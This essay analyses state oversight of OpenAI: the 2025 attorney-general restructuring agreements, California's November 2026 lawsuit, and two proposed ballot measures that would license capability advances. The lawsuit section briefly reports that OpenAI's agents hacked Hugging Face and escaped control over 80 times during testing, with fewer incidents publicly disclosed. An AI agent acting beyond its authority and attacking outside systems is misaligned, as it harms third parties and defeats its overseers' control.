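OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It later did most of its work through a for-profit company that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it proposed a conventional public benefit corporation alongside a separate nonprofit focused on philanthropy. The nonprofit would have lost control of the business and, as Not For Private Gain noted, would have had no explicit role in AI safety.

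Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review in October 2024, when news of the plan came out. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. For OpenAI these are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could act because the state supervises charities from other states if they do business or hold assets in California.

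OpenAI needed each attorney general to promise not to object. Fortune (2025) called Delaware's promise "a critical regulatory hurdle", but it was not a licence. An attorney general who objected would probably have had to sue and persuade a judge that the plan misused charitable assets. Even a weak case could have delayed the deal for a long time, which gave both officials a strong position in the negotiations.

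OpenAI changed its plan in May 2025 and agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. Jennings attributed the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI was also under pressure from Musk, who was suing it over the same issue, and from several advocacy groups that had petitioned Bonta. But the attorneys general probably deserve much of the credit, because only they could offer OpenAI the assurance it needed.

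Jennings spent several more months reviewing the revised plan, with help from independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. OpenAI signed the agreement with California on October 27, and Jennings issued her statement of no objection the next day.

### What the agreements contain

The two states obtained nearly the same commitments, and the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets them out in the most detail. Only the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company's mission must be identical to the nonprofit's, and the company needs the nonprofit's written consent to change that mission, sell material assets or create new shares that can vote for directors.

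This control lasts only as long as the nonprofit holds a special class of shares, called Class N. Under the agreement, the nonprofit's board decides whether to give up the shares.

The nonprofit also received about 26 percent of the company, worth $130 billion at the time, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The California agreement does not include this figure and refers only to terms that are fair or reasonable to the nonprofit from a financial point of view. It also sets no minimum for the stake, so new share issues can dilute it. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. Not For Private Gain calculated that if all of that money bought new shares, the nonprofit's stake fell to about 22.3 percent, although its value rose to about $190 billion.

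On safety and security issues, the agreements replace Delaware's balancing duty with a stricter rule, under which the company's directors may consider only the mission and not stockholders' financial interests. The board in the earlier example could still count the gains to users as a reason to release its model, because the mission is to benefit humanity, but it could no longer count the gains to investors. The agreements do not define "safety and security issues", so a board that wanted to consider profits could try to treat a release date as a commercial matter.

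The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce risks, and can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. The company and the nonprofit must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security decisions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, though he may attend all the company's board meetings.

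The attorney general's own rights are much weaker than the committee's, as this table shows for California.

| Decision | Who makes it | What the attorney general gets |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | The company, subject to the safety committee | No notice |
| Changing the committee's contractual approval right | The company and the nonprofit | A prompt copy of any material amendment |
| Materially changing the committee's authority | The nonprofit | Advance notice, with no fixed period |
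| Changing the company's mission or who controls it | The company, with the nonprofit's consent | 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents |
| Moving either headquarters out of California | The nonprofit or the company | 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents |
| Ending the agreement | OpenAI's nonprofit and the attorney general together | A veto |

The 21 days start only when the notice includes all the material facts. The attorney general can hire experts to review the change and charge the nonprofit for their reasonable costs. But the agreement does not let the attorney general refuse the change, and the nonprofit can consent to it after 21 days unless a court stops it.

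The agreement also requires OpenAI's senior managers to be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee to be available twice a year. The company must publish a report on its mission at least once a year, which is more than Delaware's statute requires.

If OpenAI breaks its promises, the attorney general can take the dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court. The agreement has no fixed penalty and no clause that automatically reverses the restructuring, so the state would have to ask a judge for an order, presumably one requiring OpenAI to keep its promises. If OpenAI had given false information during the review, the state could also argue that it was no longer bound by its own promise not to object, which depended on accurate information. Another of the California ballot measures would have given agreements like this one statutory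 force.

The nonprofit is the only OpenAI entity that is party to the agreement. The company that trains the models did not sign in its own name, so the state may have to enforce some of the promises through the nonprofit's duty to control that company.

### An approval used once

The attorneys general exercised something close to an approval power in 2025, because OpenAI needed their assurance before it acted and they obtained conditions in return. They also had no short deadline. Jennings's review took more than a year, whereas Oldham's commission would have had 45 days to review an uncertified company's notice.

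But the attorneys general approved only a corporate restructuring. The agreements have not required OpenAI to get permission from either state for any model it has trained or released since. The attorneys general get another chance to object only if OpenAI proposes one of the listed changes, and they must then go to court to stop it.

A private trust elects some of Anthropic's directors, and it serves a similar purpose to the nonprofit's control of OpenAI. No attorney general negotiated the trust's terms, because Anthropic never held charitable assets. Future founders can avoid this kind of supervision by attorneys general if they start a business instead of a nonprofit, and OpenAI's experience gives them a reason to do so.

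The agreements did preserve an approval power over models, but OpenAI's safety committee holds it. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He also testified that the company had not pushed back. This is good evidence that the committee's power is real, although the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or why.

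### Objections and replies

Some critics wanted the attorneys general to reject the deal. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had operated as a for-profit business since at least November 2023. Robert Weissman, the group's co-president, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony is some evidence against this, but a committee's delay of two releases falls far short of showing that the nonprofit directs the company.

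The overlap between the two boards is a more serious objection. The nonprofit's power to dismiss the company's directors is a weak check if the same people sit on both boards. The California agreement required the nonprofit to have, within a year, one director besides Kolter who was not on the company's board. OpenAI met this condition in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. But the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, points out that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards. To dismiss the company's whole board, at least four of those nine would have to vote for their own removal.

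Not For Private Gain also doubts that the safety committee has enough support. The committee's members work part-time, and the group found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". That description is hard to reconcile with an agreement that makes the nonprofit's committee the final check on the company.

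Other critics question whether the nonprofit received enough. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition has asked Bonta for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI goes public, according to the Economic Security Project. Delaware had already hired its own financial adviser for the 2025 deal, but the fair price may look different once public investors value the company.

The attorneys general defended the result as a large improvement on OpenAI's first plan. Jennings stressed that safety would come first and the nonprofit would stay in control. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta emphasised that OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose and remain in California. Both promised to keep monitoring OpenAI, and Jennings added that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

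OpenAI (2025) had told Bonta in May that it was complying with its legal obligations and that a fair account of the facts would refute many of its critics' arguments. Those critics had also argued about the extent of Bonta's authority and whether California or Delaware law applied. The agreement settled part of this in practice, with Delaware law governing the directors' duties but a California court hearing disputes.

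As of late 2026, neither attorney general is known to have gone to court over the agreements or amended them. In September, Not For Private Gain found no sign that OpenAI had changed the company's charter or done anything that required the 21 days' notice. It listed three commitments that OpenAI might be breaking: the rule that only the mission may be considered in safety decisions, the duty to give the nonprofit enough resources, and the requirement that most of the company's directors be independent. These are suspicions more than findings, because OpenAI has not published the contracts needed to confirm them or rule them out.

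### California's November 2026 lawsuit

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on November 16, 2026, over the July attack in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* bases the suit on public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The suit does not claim breach of the 2025 agreement, which the complaint's introduction does not mention.

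Bonta alleges that OpenAI lacked adequate safeguards when it tested models it knew to be dangerous, and that it misled the public about its precautions. OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI had announced stricter isolation and more monitoring in August. It maintained that the July attack had not affected its customers' data.

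California could have brought the same claims against a company that had never been a charity. Florida had no restructuring agreement with OpenAI, but it had already sued the company in June on grounds that included consumer protection, negligence and nuisance (PPC Land, 2026).

This is a narrower use of charity law than the attorneys general had suggested. In 2025 they told OpenAI that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that they would enforce it, according to Value The Markets' *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*. Bonta could still bring such a claim because he reserved all his rights in the agreement. He may have preferred consumer law because it carries fixed penalties and applies directly to the company.

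Those penalties could be small. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000. The court could count far more if it found that OpenAI had misled many people. The requested court orders probably matter more, because a judge could restrict how OpenAI tests its models. But the state would first have to win its case, or at least persuade the judge to act before trial.

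The suit also suggests that the agreement's requirements to share information have not worked well. OpenAI had agreed to regular meetings and to provide timely information about its operations, but Bonta still needed subpoenas to investigate the attack. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), he accuses OpenAI of answering them with blog posts and redacted messages. The agreement does not specifically require OpenAI to tell the attorney general when it loses control of a model.

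## The proposed California Charitable Trust Oversight Board

Initiative 25-0032, a California ballot measure, would have used charity law to require OpenAI to get approval from a new state board before each significant advance in its technology. OpenAI could not have proceeded while the board was deciding. The attorneys general's 2025 agreements relied on the same body of law but gave neither state a say over OpenAI's models.

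Poornima Ramarao filed the measure on December 1, 2025. Her son, Suchir Balaji, was a former OpenAI employee who died in November 2024. The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI), an advocacy group, sponsored the campaign. Ramarao amended much of the measure on January 5, 2026. The details below come from the amended version, the *California Charitable Fraud Prevention Act* (2026).

The measure builds on an older complaint about OpenAI. In January 2025, the *Charitable coalition letter on OpenAI conversion* (2025) questioned whether OpenAI was obeying the rule that a charity's earnings may not benefit private shareholders, since investors could receive up to 100 times their money before the nonprofit gained anything. Ramarao adds that a nonprofit's control over a company is itself a charitable asset, so a nonprofit that gives up its right to appoint the company's directors has wasted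 something that belonged to the public.

### Why OpenAI is covered

The measure applies to "charitable research organizations" that go through a "conversion", and to the resulting companies. These organizations are nonprofits that had federal tax exemption, did research or developed technology, and either registered with California's attorney general or held charitable assets in the state. A conversion includes transferring substantial assets to a for-profit company, or setting up a structure in which a nonprofit keeps control rights over such a company.

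In its 2025 agreement with the California Department of Justice, OpenAI acknowledged that its nonprofit holds charitable assets in California and keeps control of the new public benefit corporation. The measure would therefore clearly cover both the OpenAI Foundation, as the controlling nonprofit, and OpenAI Group, as the company that received the nonprofit's operations.

Developers that started as businesses, such as Anthropic and Google, would be covered only if they acquired assets or control rights from a charitable research organisation. The board could therefore hold back OpenAI's next model while a competitor released a more dangerous one.

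The definitions cover more organizations outside AI than Ramarao probably intended. Control rights include the right to attend a company's board meetings, so a private university seems to qualify if it spins off a start-up and keeps an observer on the start-up's board. The university would then need an annual certificate from the Oversight Board, and three-quarters of its trustees would have to be independent of the start-up.

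### Who would sit on the board

Five statewide elected officials would choose the board's seven members. The governor and the attorney general would appoint two each, and the secretary of state, the controller and the treasurer would appoint one each. The legislature would have no role in choosing members, whereas under Oldham's measure it would have chosen two of the commissioners.

The officials must give primary consideration to a public list of at least thirty candidates, which a nine-member expert committee draws up. The University of California's Academic Senate picks three committee members from California universities, and the State Bar picks three experts in nonprofit or fiduciary law. The other three come from organisations working on subjects such as AI safety or existential risk, through a process the attorney general sets up in consultation with those organisations.

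An official can appoint someone who is not on the list, but must explain the choice in writing and show that the person meets the same criteria. If an official misses the appointment deadline, the committee nominates a candidate, who takes the seat unless the official objects within 30 days.

The conflict rules are stricter than Oldham's. Members may not have worked for a covered company in the previous five years, and may not work for one for three years after leaving the board. Listed candidates also may not have a "material financial relationship" with a covered company's significant competitors, customers, suppliers or investors. Ramarao sets no minimum shareholding and makes no exception for diversified funds, so a single share in Microsoft, a major OpenAI investor, would disqualify a candidate, and an index fund that holds Microsoft might too.

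The board needs five votes to adopt a compliance standard, amend its regulations, revoke a certificate or issue an emergency order. Other decisions need only a majority of the members present, and four members make a quorum. At a meeting of four, three members could refuse a new model indefinitely, although it would take five to stop an existing one for ten days. The lower requirement seems to apply to renewals as well, so a majority without the five votes to revoke a company's certificate could wait for it to expire and decline to renew it.

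### Turning "benefit humanity" into a standard

A court would struggle to decide whether a particular product release broke OpenAI's promise to benefit all of humanity. The board would therefore define what each company's promises require in practice and how to measure compliance. It would look at the company's charter, its commitments to the attorney general, its appeals to donors, and its written public statements about using its technology for the public good. It would also count statements by a company's predecessors, so it would hold OpenAI to what it published when it was purely a charity.

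Anyone may propose a standard, including the company. Suppose a resident proposes that OpenAI give outside evaluators 30 days with each new model, and OpenAI offers ten. The board would compare the two proposals on seven criteria:

- faithfulness to the company's commitments
- effectiveness in achieving their purposes
- measurability and enforceability
- feasibility
- protection of the public
- consistency with the measure's definition of safety and security
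- adaptability to changing circumstances

The board must adopt the proposal that does best overall, or combine elements of several, and explain in writing why it rejected the alternatives. If the proposals satisfy the criteria about equally well, it must adopt OpenAI's. The tie rule gives the company a reason to offer a serious proposal instead of just opposing everyone else's. But the board decides whether there is a tie, and with seven unweighted criteria it could usually find a reason to prefer one proposal.

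The board may not adopt an infeasible standard, but the company has to prove infeasibility by showing that it could not meet the standard "with reasonable effort given available technology, resources, and expertise". Lower profits and higher costs are not enough. OpenAI would lose if it argued only that 30 days of testing would reduce its sales. It would probably win against a rule requiring a perfect test for deception, because nobody knows how to build one.

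The board can require a safeguard that no other company has adopted. This avoids the main weakness of Oldham's delay orders, which depend on a certified rival having done better.

The standards could cover much more than dangerous models. For a company that has promised to benefit humanity or the public, Ramarao defines safety and security to include privacy, environmental sustainability, the prevention of discrimination and a fair distribution of economic gains. Standards must be reasonably necessary to fulfil the company's own commitments, but this excludes little when the commitment is to all of humanity. A nonprofit that had promised only to cure one disease would face narrower standards, which would give future founders a reason to promise less.

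The process would also be easy to overload. There is no limit on the number of proposals, and the board must explain each dismissal. OpenAI has 30 days after each proposal is made to object that the proposal is infeasible. A campaign group could use a chatbot to write thousands of proposals in a day, and both the board and OpenAI would have to deal with them.

### Applying for a determination of consistency

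A covered company that develops "transformative technology", which includes advanced AI, would have to apply to the board before any material expansion of its capabilities. The board would define material expansion by regulation, but the definition would have to include training significantly more capable systems, deploying new capabilities, reaching substantially larger populations, and acquiring much more computing power or data. OpenAI might therefore need one approval to obtain the computing power for a model, another to train the model, and a third to release it.

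The company pays up to $100,000 per application and asks for a "determination of consistency", which is a finding that the expansion fits its charitable mission and public safety. If the company has a valid certificate, the board must approve the expansion unless it finds at least one of the following:

- The expansion would create unacceptable risks to safety and security.
- It would be inconsistent with the charitable mission.
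- The company has failed to implement adequate safety measures.
- The expansion would not be in the public interest.

These grounds put the burden on the board, but the last is so broad that the other three hardly matter. A board that disliked a company's chief executive could probably cite some public interest to justify refusing its application, which is the kind of abuse the Cato Institute fears.

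The board can also approve an expansion with conditions, such as outside audits or limits on deployment. If the company has no valid certificate, the board must normally refuse approval until the company complies with the measure. One section allows approval if the company has made substantial progress and commits to full compliance by a set date, but another says flatly that a company without a certificate "shall not receive" a determination.

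The board should decide within 90 days of receiving a complete application. It can take longer if it determines that it needs more time and explains why in writing. Ramarao does not limit the length or number of these extensions. An application is not deemed approved when the deadline passes, and the company may not proceed until the board approves, so the determination functions as a licence. *Regulates Certain Nonprofit Research Organizations and Associated For-Profit Entities* (2026), the California Attorney General's official summary for the petition, accurately describes it as a duty to obtain the board's approval.

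Unlike Oldham's delay orders, a refusal does not expire. The company can challenge it in court within 30 days, but the refusal normally stays in force during the case. To suspend it, the company must show that it is likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. The court decides legal questions for itself and usually accepts the board's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them. Repeated extensions would be harder to challenge, because only final decisions can be challenged this way. The company would instead have to ask a court to order the board to decide, and the court might well accept that the board needs more than 90 days for a complicated model.

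If voters had approved the measure on November 3, 2026, the board would have had until late August 2027 to take office and another year to write its first regulations. Until then, OpenAI would only have had to give 90 days' notice of a "material expansion," a term no regulation would yet have defined.

### Certificates and the nonprofit's directors

Every covered company or nonprofit needs a "mission compliance certification", which the board renews each year. The board must issue the certification if the applicant substantially complies with the board's standards, the applicant's conversion agreement and the rest of the measure. Before revoking a certification, the board must give notice, hold a hearing if asked, and normally allow at least 60 days to fix the problem. A company without a certification can keep selling its existing models, but may not train or release a significantly better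 one.

The conversion agreement would become much easier to enforce. A breach would carry a penalty of up to $5 million, and courts would have to resolve any ambiguity in favour of the charitable mission. For example, OpenAI's agreement does not define "safety and security issues", so a court would have to read the phrase broadly. OpenAI and the attorney general could end the agreement only with the consent of the board and a court.

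Ramarao also wanted to stop a company's managers from capturing the nonprofit that is supposed to control it. Experts had told CalMatters that OpenAI's for-profit company could end up in charge in many ways. The measure requires at least three-quarters of the nonprofit's directors to be independent of the company, and generally bans people from sitting on both boards. Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors would have to be independent, so at least seven of the nine who also sit on the company's board would have to step down.

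These rules are poorly drafted. One exception lets a single director sit on both boards if they count as independent, but the definition of independence excludes anyone who sits on the company's board, so no one could use the exception.

The notice rule for vetoes is a more serious mistake. The nonprofit must give the board 60 days' notice before "exercising or waiving any veto, consent, or approval right", and the board can extend this by another 60 days. Read literally, this would make OpenAI's safety committee, which is part of the nonprofit, wait two months before it could formally block a dangerous model. Although the wording is clear, a court would probably try to avoid this result, because the measure directs courts to interpret it in favour of the public.

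### Ten-day orders and ordinary penalties

The board can issue a temporary cease and desist order against a covered company only if it determines that there is an imminent risk of serious harm to the public or of an irreversible violation of the company's public benefit commitments. The order can require the company to halt an activity or suspend a deployed technology, though Oldham left the second power uncertain.

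The order lapses after ten days unless a court extends it at the board's request. The company can ask for review within five days, and the court must hear that request within ten days of filing. If the company files on the fifth day, the hearing could come as late as the fifteenth, by which time the order would have lapsed unless the court had extended it.

A company that ignored the order for all ten days would owe at most $5 million, plus any penalties for other violations. OpenAI might find it cheaper to pay than to withdraw a popular model. But the board could also revoke the company's certificate immediately and refuse its next application, which is a larger risk for the company than the fine.

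The penalty for expanding without approval is up to $10 million per violation, plus any commercial benefit from the expansion. Losing all the profits from a new model would hurt OpenAI far more than a $10 million penalty. Wilful violations are misdemeanours punishable by up to a year in jail.

Private citizens could also sue, including California residents, donors, employees and anyone "who would benefit from fulfillment" of the company's commitments. If a company has promised to benefit humanity, this would include everyone. Successful plaintiffs would receive 25 to 50 percent of the money collected, plus legal fees. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-032* (2026) estimates that the measure would likely cost the state between millions and tens of millions of dollars a year, but could cost as much as the low hundreds of millions, depending partly on how often people sued.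 New fees and penalties would generally cover these costs.

### Is the recapture fee credible?

The most severe sanction is the "charitable asset recapture fee". A covered company or nonprofit would owe it after any of five events:

- It gives up or dilutes the nonprofit's control rights without a court's approval.
- It commits a material breach of its conversion agreement and does not fix it in time.
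- It leaves California and stops complying with the measure.
- It evades the measure or commits charitable fraud.
- The board revokes its certificate and does not reinstate it within a year.

The fee is the largest of three amounts: the market value of all the charitable assets, the value of the nonprofit's shares and control rights, and a sum named in the conversion agreement. The OpenAI Foundation's interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion in rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The fee would probably be at least that large, and more if an appraiser priced control separately.

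It could be several times larger, because charitable assets include anything "derived" from the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI's technology grew out of the nonprofit's research, so an appraiser could count most of the company as charitable assets. The company was valued at $852 billion in March 2026.

A fee of this size makes sense for the first event, because if the nonprofit handed control to investors for nothing, the public would lose roughly what the fee would recover. It makes much less sense for the last one. If the board revoked OpenAI's certificate because the company had missed an environmental standard, and the dispute lasted 13 months, OpenAI would owe the same $167 billion or more. OpenAI would have a strong argument that this was an excessive fine, which both the US and California constitutions forbid.

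Collecting the money would also be hard. If the Foundation had to pay, the state would be taking the assets that the measure is supposed to protect, although the money would have to go to similar charitable purposes. If OpenAI Group had to pay, it would need more than the $122 billion it raised in March 2026. A board that knew this would hesitate to take any step that led to the fee, and OpenAI could count on that. The threat of the fee is therefore believable against a deliberate abandonment of control but not against smaller violations.

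The fee could still affect OpenAI before anyone tried to collect it. A lien on the charitable assets would secure the fee, and the attorney general could record the lien publicly. Lenders and investors would probably worry about a claim that large, particularly if OpenAI wanted to sell shares to the public.

### Binding a company that never agreed

Ramarao frames the fee as something a covered company "shall agree" to pay, and the attorney general must demand that agreement before approving any future conversion. This should work for a nonprofit that has not yet restructured, because only the attorney general can give the approval it wants. The same agreement would have to bind later buyers of the assets.

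OpenAI restructured before the measure existed. Its agreement with California contains no such fee and states that it includes all the terms the parties agreed on. The measure treats that agreement as a conversion agreement and applies the fee provisions to every company that has one, so Ramarao clearly meant to include OpenAI. But requiring OpenAI to agree to a fee is different from OpenAI having agreed to one. It is also unclear whether the fee would bind OpenAI Group, because only the nonprofit is a party to the 2025 agreement.

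The board could try to get the missing promise by refusing to certify OpenAI until the company accepted the fee. OpenAI could not release a better model without a certificate, so it would probably sign or sue. If it sued, it could argue that the state was using a threat to rewrite a settled agreement.

Alternatively, the state could argue that the fee needs no agreement, since legislatures often impose penalties on people who never consented to them. This argument is more plausible if OpenAI did something after the measure took effect, such as giving up the nonprofit's control in 2028. But the fee would then be an ordinary statutory penalty, and courts would apply the constitutional limits on fines in full, despite the contractual language.

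The legal case for the fee is thus weakest against OpenAI, the company that prompted the measure. The Legislative Analyst's Office thought it unclear whether the state and federal constitutions would allow all of the measure's provisions. Ramarao seems to have expected legal trouble, because the measure states what should remain in effect if a court strikes down the fee or the measure's application to past conversions.

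### What changed from the first filing

Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)* describes the December filing as aimed more directly at undoing OpenAI's restructuring. The table compares that filing with the January text.

| | December 2025 filing | January 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Charitable Research Oversight Board | California Charitable Trust Oversight Board |
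| Position | Independent board within the state's Department of Justice | Separate state agency |
| Size threshold | More than $1 billion in assets | None for a nonprofit that converts |
| Members | Seven to nine, including a Nobel laureate, professors, authors of proposals and up to two former employees | Seven, whom five elected officials appoint |
| Past conversions | The board could reverse those since January 1, 2024 | The board has no power of its own to reverse them |
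| Main control | Assets must serve their original charitable purpose | Annual certificates and approval of capability expansions |

The amendment dropped the most drastic remedy, reversing the restructuring, which would have meant deciding what to do with the shares of investors who had put billions of dollars into the new company. The January text mostly leaves the new structure in place and regulates what OpenAI does with it. A court could still cancel a transaction that broke the new law, but the October 2025 restructuring came before that law.

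The January amendment also bars former OpenAI employees from the board until five years after they leave. The first version had reserved seats for former employees who had shown commitment to the charitable mission. The change makes the board look more neutral but keeps out recent insiders, who would know the most about how OpenAI tests its models.

Without the $1 billion threshold, the measure was less obviously a law about one company, but it placed a greater burden on small nonprofits. The threshold would have exempted most of them from rules that suit them poorly.

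### Failure to qualify

The state cleared the measure for circulation on February 4, 2026, and gave Ramarao until August 3 to submit 546,651 valid signatures, according to the California Secretary of State. Ballotpedia reports a 2024 average cost of $15.08 per required signature, and at that rate the petition would have cost about $8.2 million. The campaign began without a wealthy backer, and its website carried an open letter asking Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and other rich people for money.

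CANI's public appeal to Musk for funds was awkward. OpenAI had already accused the group of breaking lobbying laws and having hidden ties to him in a complaint to California's Fair Political Practices Commission, according to KCMO Talk Radio's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk*. The appeal does not show whether such ties existed.

The petition failed on August 14, 2026. Hackeling (2026) reported in a memorandum to county officials, *Failure of 2009, Related to Charitable Assets*, that the signatures filed across all counties fell short of the required number. The memorandum gives no total, so it does not show whether the campaign came close or filed any signatures at all. The deadline for the November 2026 ballot had passed on June 25, so a successful petition in August would have had to wait for a later election.

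## The proposed Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission and the withdrawal of the ballot measures

Initiative 25-0033 would have required AI companies that are public benefit corporations or nonprofits to get a state commission's approval before substantially expanding what their systems can do. The reasoning was that these companies have promised to serve the public. Alexander Oldham filed it on December 1, 2025, together with the AI Safety Commission measure, and withdrew both in February 2026.

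Oldham submitted measure 25-0033 as the "California Public Benefit AI Accountability Act", according to ArcaMax. It is much harsher than the other measure, which Oldham softened in January by replacing licences with certificates. The file number 25-0033 lacks the suffix that marks an amended measure, so he seems to have left this one unchanged.

### What the commission would control

The commission would have had seven appointed members with specified expertise. It would have been an independent body within the California Department of Justice, which would have exercised the commission's powers until the commission was ready, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-033* (2026). This would have avoided the long gap in Ramarao's measure, under which OpenAI would only have had to give notice until the new board had written its rules. It would also have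 temporarily given the attorney general, who heads the department, a great deal of power. If voters had approved the measure on November 3, 2026, Bonta's department would probably have been deciding, within weeks of suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, whether the company could train its next model.

Each covered company would have had to submit a public benefit plan for the commission's approval. The plan would have explained how the company would fulfil its public benefit or humanitarian commitments, keep its systems safe and under human oversight, and address concerns about its governance and concentration of power. The California Attorney General's *Initiative 25-0033* (2026), the petition's official summary, adds a duty to assist workers displaced by AI.

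The commission would also have held an annual public competition for better ways to meet these objectives, and would have judged the companies' plans comparatively. If OpenAI's plan had relied on its own staff to watch its agents during tests, and a university group had proposed a workable system of outside monitors, the commission could have cited that proposal when reviewing the plan. Oldham's other measure lets a regulator demand only what a certified rival already does, so it cannot address a danger that every company neglects. A competition could produce a safeguard against such a danger. However, the winning idea would be untested at the scale of a frontier developer, and a proposal can look better than a working safeguard because its faults have not shown up yet. Neither official account explains whether a winning proposal would bind the companies, though the commission's power to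 issue binding directives suggests that it could have imposed one.

The proposed commission's strongest power was over capability expansions. In the petition summaries, the California Attorney General described the safety measure as requiring companies to "notify" its commission before expanding, and this measure as requiring them to "obtain Commission approval". Wilfully expanding without approval would have been a felony. The official accounts mention no deadline for the commission's decision and no automatic approval if it failed to respond, so a company would presumably have had to wait for approval, which makes the approval a licence. The accounts also give no grounds for refusal, and without such grounds a court would find it hard to tell a fair refusal from an arbitrary one.

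The commission could also have overseen certain corporate governance practices and material financial transactions, conducted audits, and issued emergency orders. A funding round like OpenAI's in March 2026, which raised $122 billion, might have needed its attention because new shares can reduce the nonprofit's stake.

### What it would have cost to comply or refuse

Covered companies would have paid between 1 and 2 percent of their California gross revenue each year. For a company with $5 billion in California revenue, that is $50 million to $100 million, compared with at most $20 million under Oldham's other measure. The Legislative Analyst expected the commission to cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, so one company of that size could probably have funded it alone. The state would have needed millions to tens of millions of dollars to set up the commission before it collected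 the first assessments.

Civil penalties would have started at 5 percent of a company's annual gross revenue and risen to as much as 100 percent if the company left a violation uncorrected long enough. The analyst describes the assessments, but not the penalties, as a share of California revenue. If worldwide revenue counted, a company with $40 billion in annual revenue would owe $2 billion for a first violation and could eventually owe the full $40 billion. If only California revenue counted, the company with $5 billion in revenue there would initially owe $250 million. Under the other measure, that company would owe at most about $164 million for defying a delay order for 60 days.

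No company could easily survive losing a year's revenue, and a court might well find such a penalty excessive. But because the penalty would increase in steps, the threat is more credible than the recapture fee in Ramarao's measure, which would have been at least $167 billion from the outset. A commission could impose 5 percent without destroying the company, and the company would know that the penalty would grow if it did nothing.

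The measure also put executives at personal risk. Anyone who knowingly violated it, or knowingly caused or permitted a violation, could be fined up to $10 million per violation, ten times the figure in the other measure. Wilful misconduct, such as unauthorised expansion or obstruction of investigations, was a felony punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $10 million or twice the financial gain. The fine for a forbidden model that earned $600 million could therefore have reached $1.2 billion. Prison would have been the main deterrent for a start-up with no revenue, since a penalty set as a percentage of revenue would have had no effect.

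A broad group of individuals could also have sued. The measure set minimum damages, which would have made suing worthwhile even for someone whose loss was small or hard to prove.

### The argument from a promise

The promise in a public benefit corporation's charter can help the company attract engineers, gain customers' trust, and make legislators feel less need to regulate it. But the public cannot enforce the promise, and no official is responsible for checking whether the company keeps it. Under Oldham's measure, a state commission would have decided what the promise requires in practice and held the company to it before each major advance, when the temptation to put profit first is greatest.

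Oldham's stated motives fit this reasoning. He told Politico, in an interview that SFist relayed, that he was afraid "a big world of AI is a big world of zero accountability" and that he wanted all AI companies to stay true to their commitments.

Critics of OpenAI had made a similar argument from charity law. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025) noted that OpenAI's founders had seen the nonprofit structure as essential to avoiding harmful AI and to letting humanity benefit broadly. It asked for the charitable assets to go to one or more nonprofits with a genuinely independent board. In Public Citizen's *California’s Attorney General Must Investigate OpenAI’s Non-Profit Status and Valuation*, Robert Weissman complained that OpenAI had abandoned its founding promise to put safety and the public interest first, and concluded that the law should stop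 treating it as a nonprofit. Both would have kept the money for the public and no longer relied on the company to fulfill the promise, whereas Oldham would have kept the company bound by it and supervised its compliance.

The argument is weaker for a public benefit corporation than for a charity. A charity receives donations and tax exemption because of its promise, so the public has paid for that promise. A public benefit corporation raises its money from investors, has no such exemption, and is formed under a statute that specifies who may sue. Founders who chose this form accepted a promise with weak enforcement, so adding a licence and prison terms later would enforce something they never agreed to.

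Legislatures often change the rules for existing businesses, and no company is entitled to the law as it stood when it incorporated. A defender of the measure could make this argument, but it would justify imposing new duties on any business for good reasons, so it doesn't depend on the promise. The promise does supply a standard. If the commission asked a company to show that a new model would benefit the public, the company could hardly complain that the question was irrelevant to its business.

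Even as a standard, the promise covers only part of the measure. The summary requires every regulated company to help displaced workers, but a company that promised to develop AI responsibly did not promise to retrain call-centre workers. The duty to help displaced workers needs its own justification, such as the pollution-law argument in Oldham's other measure.

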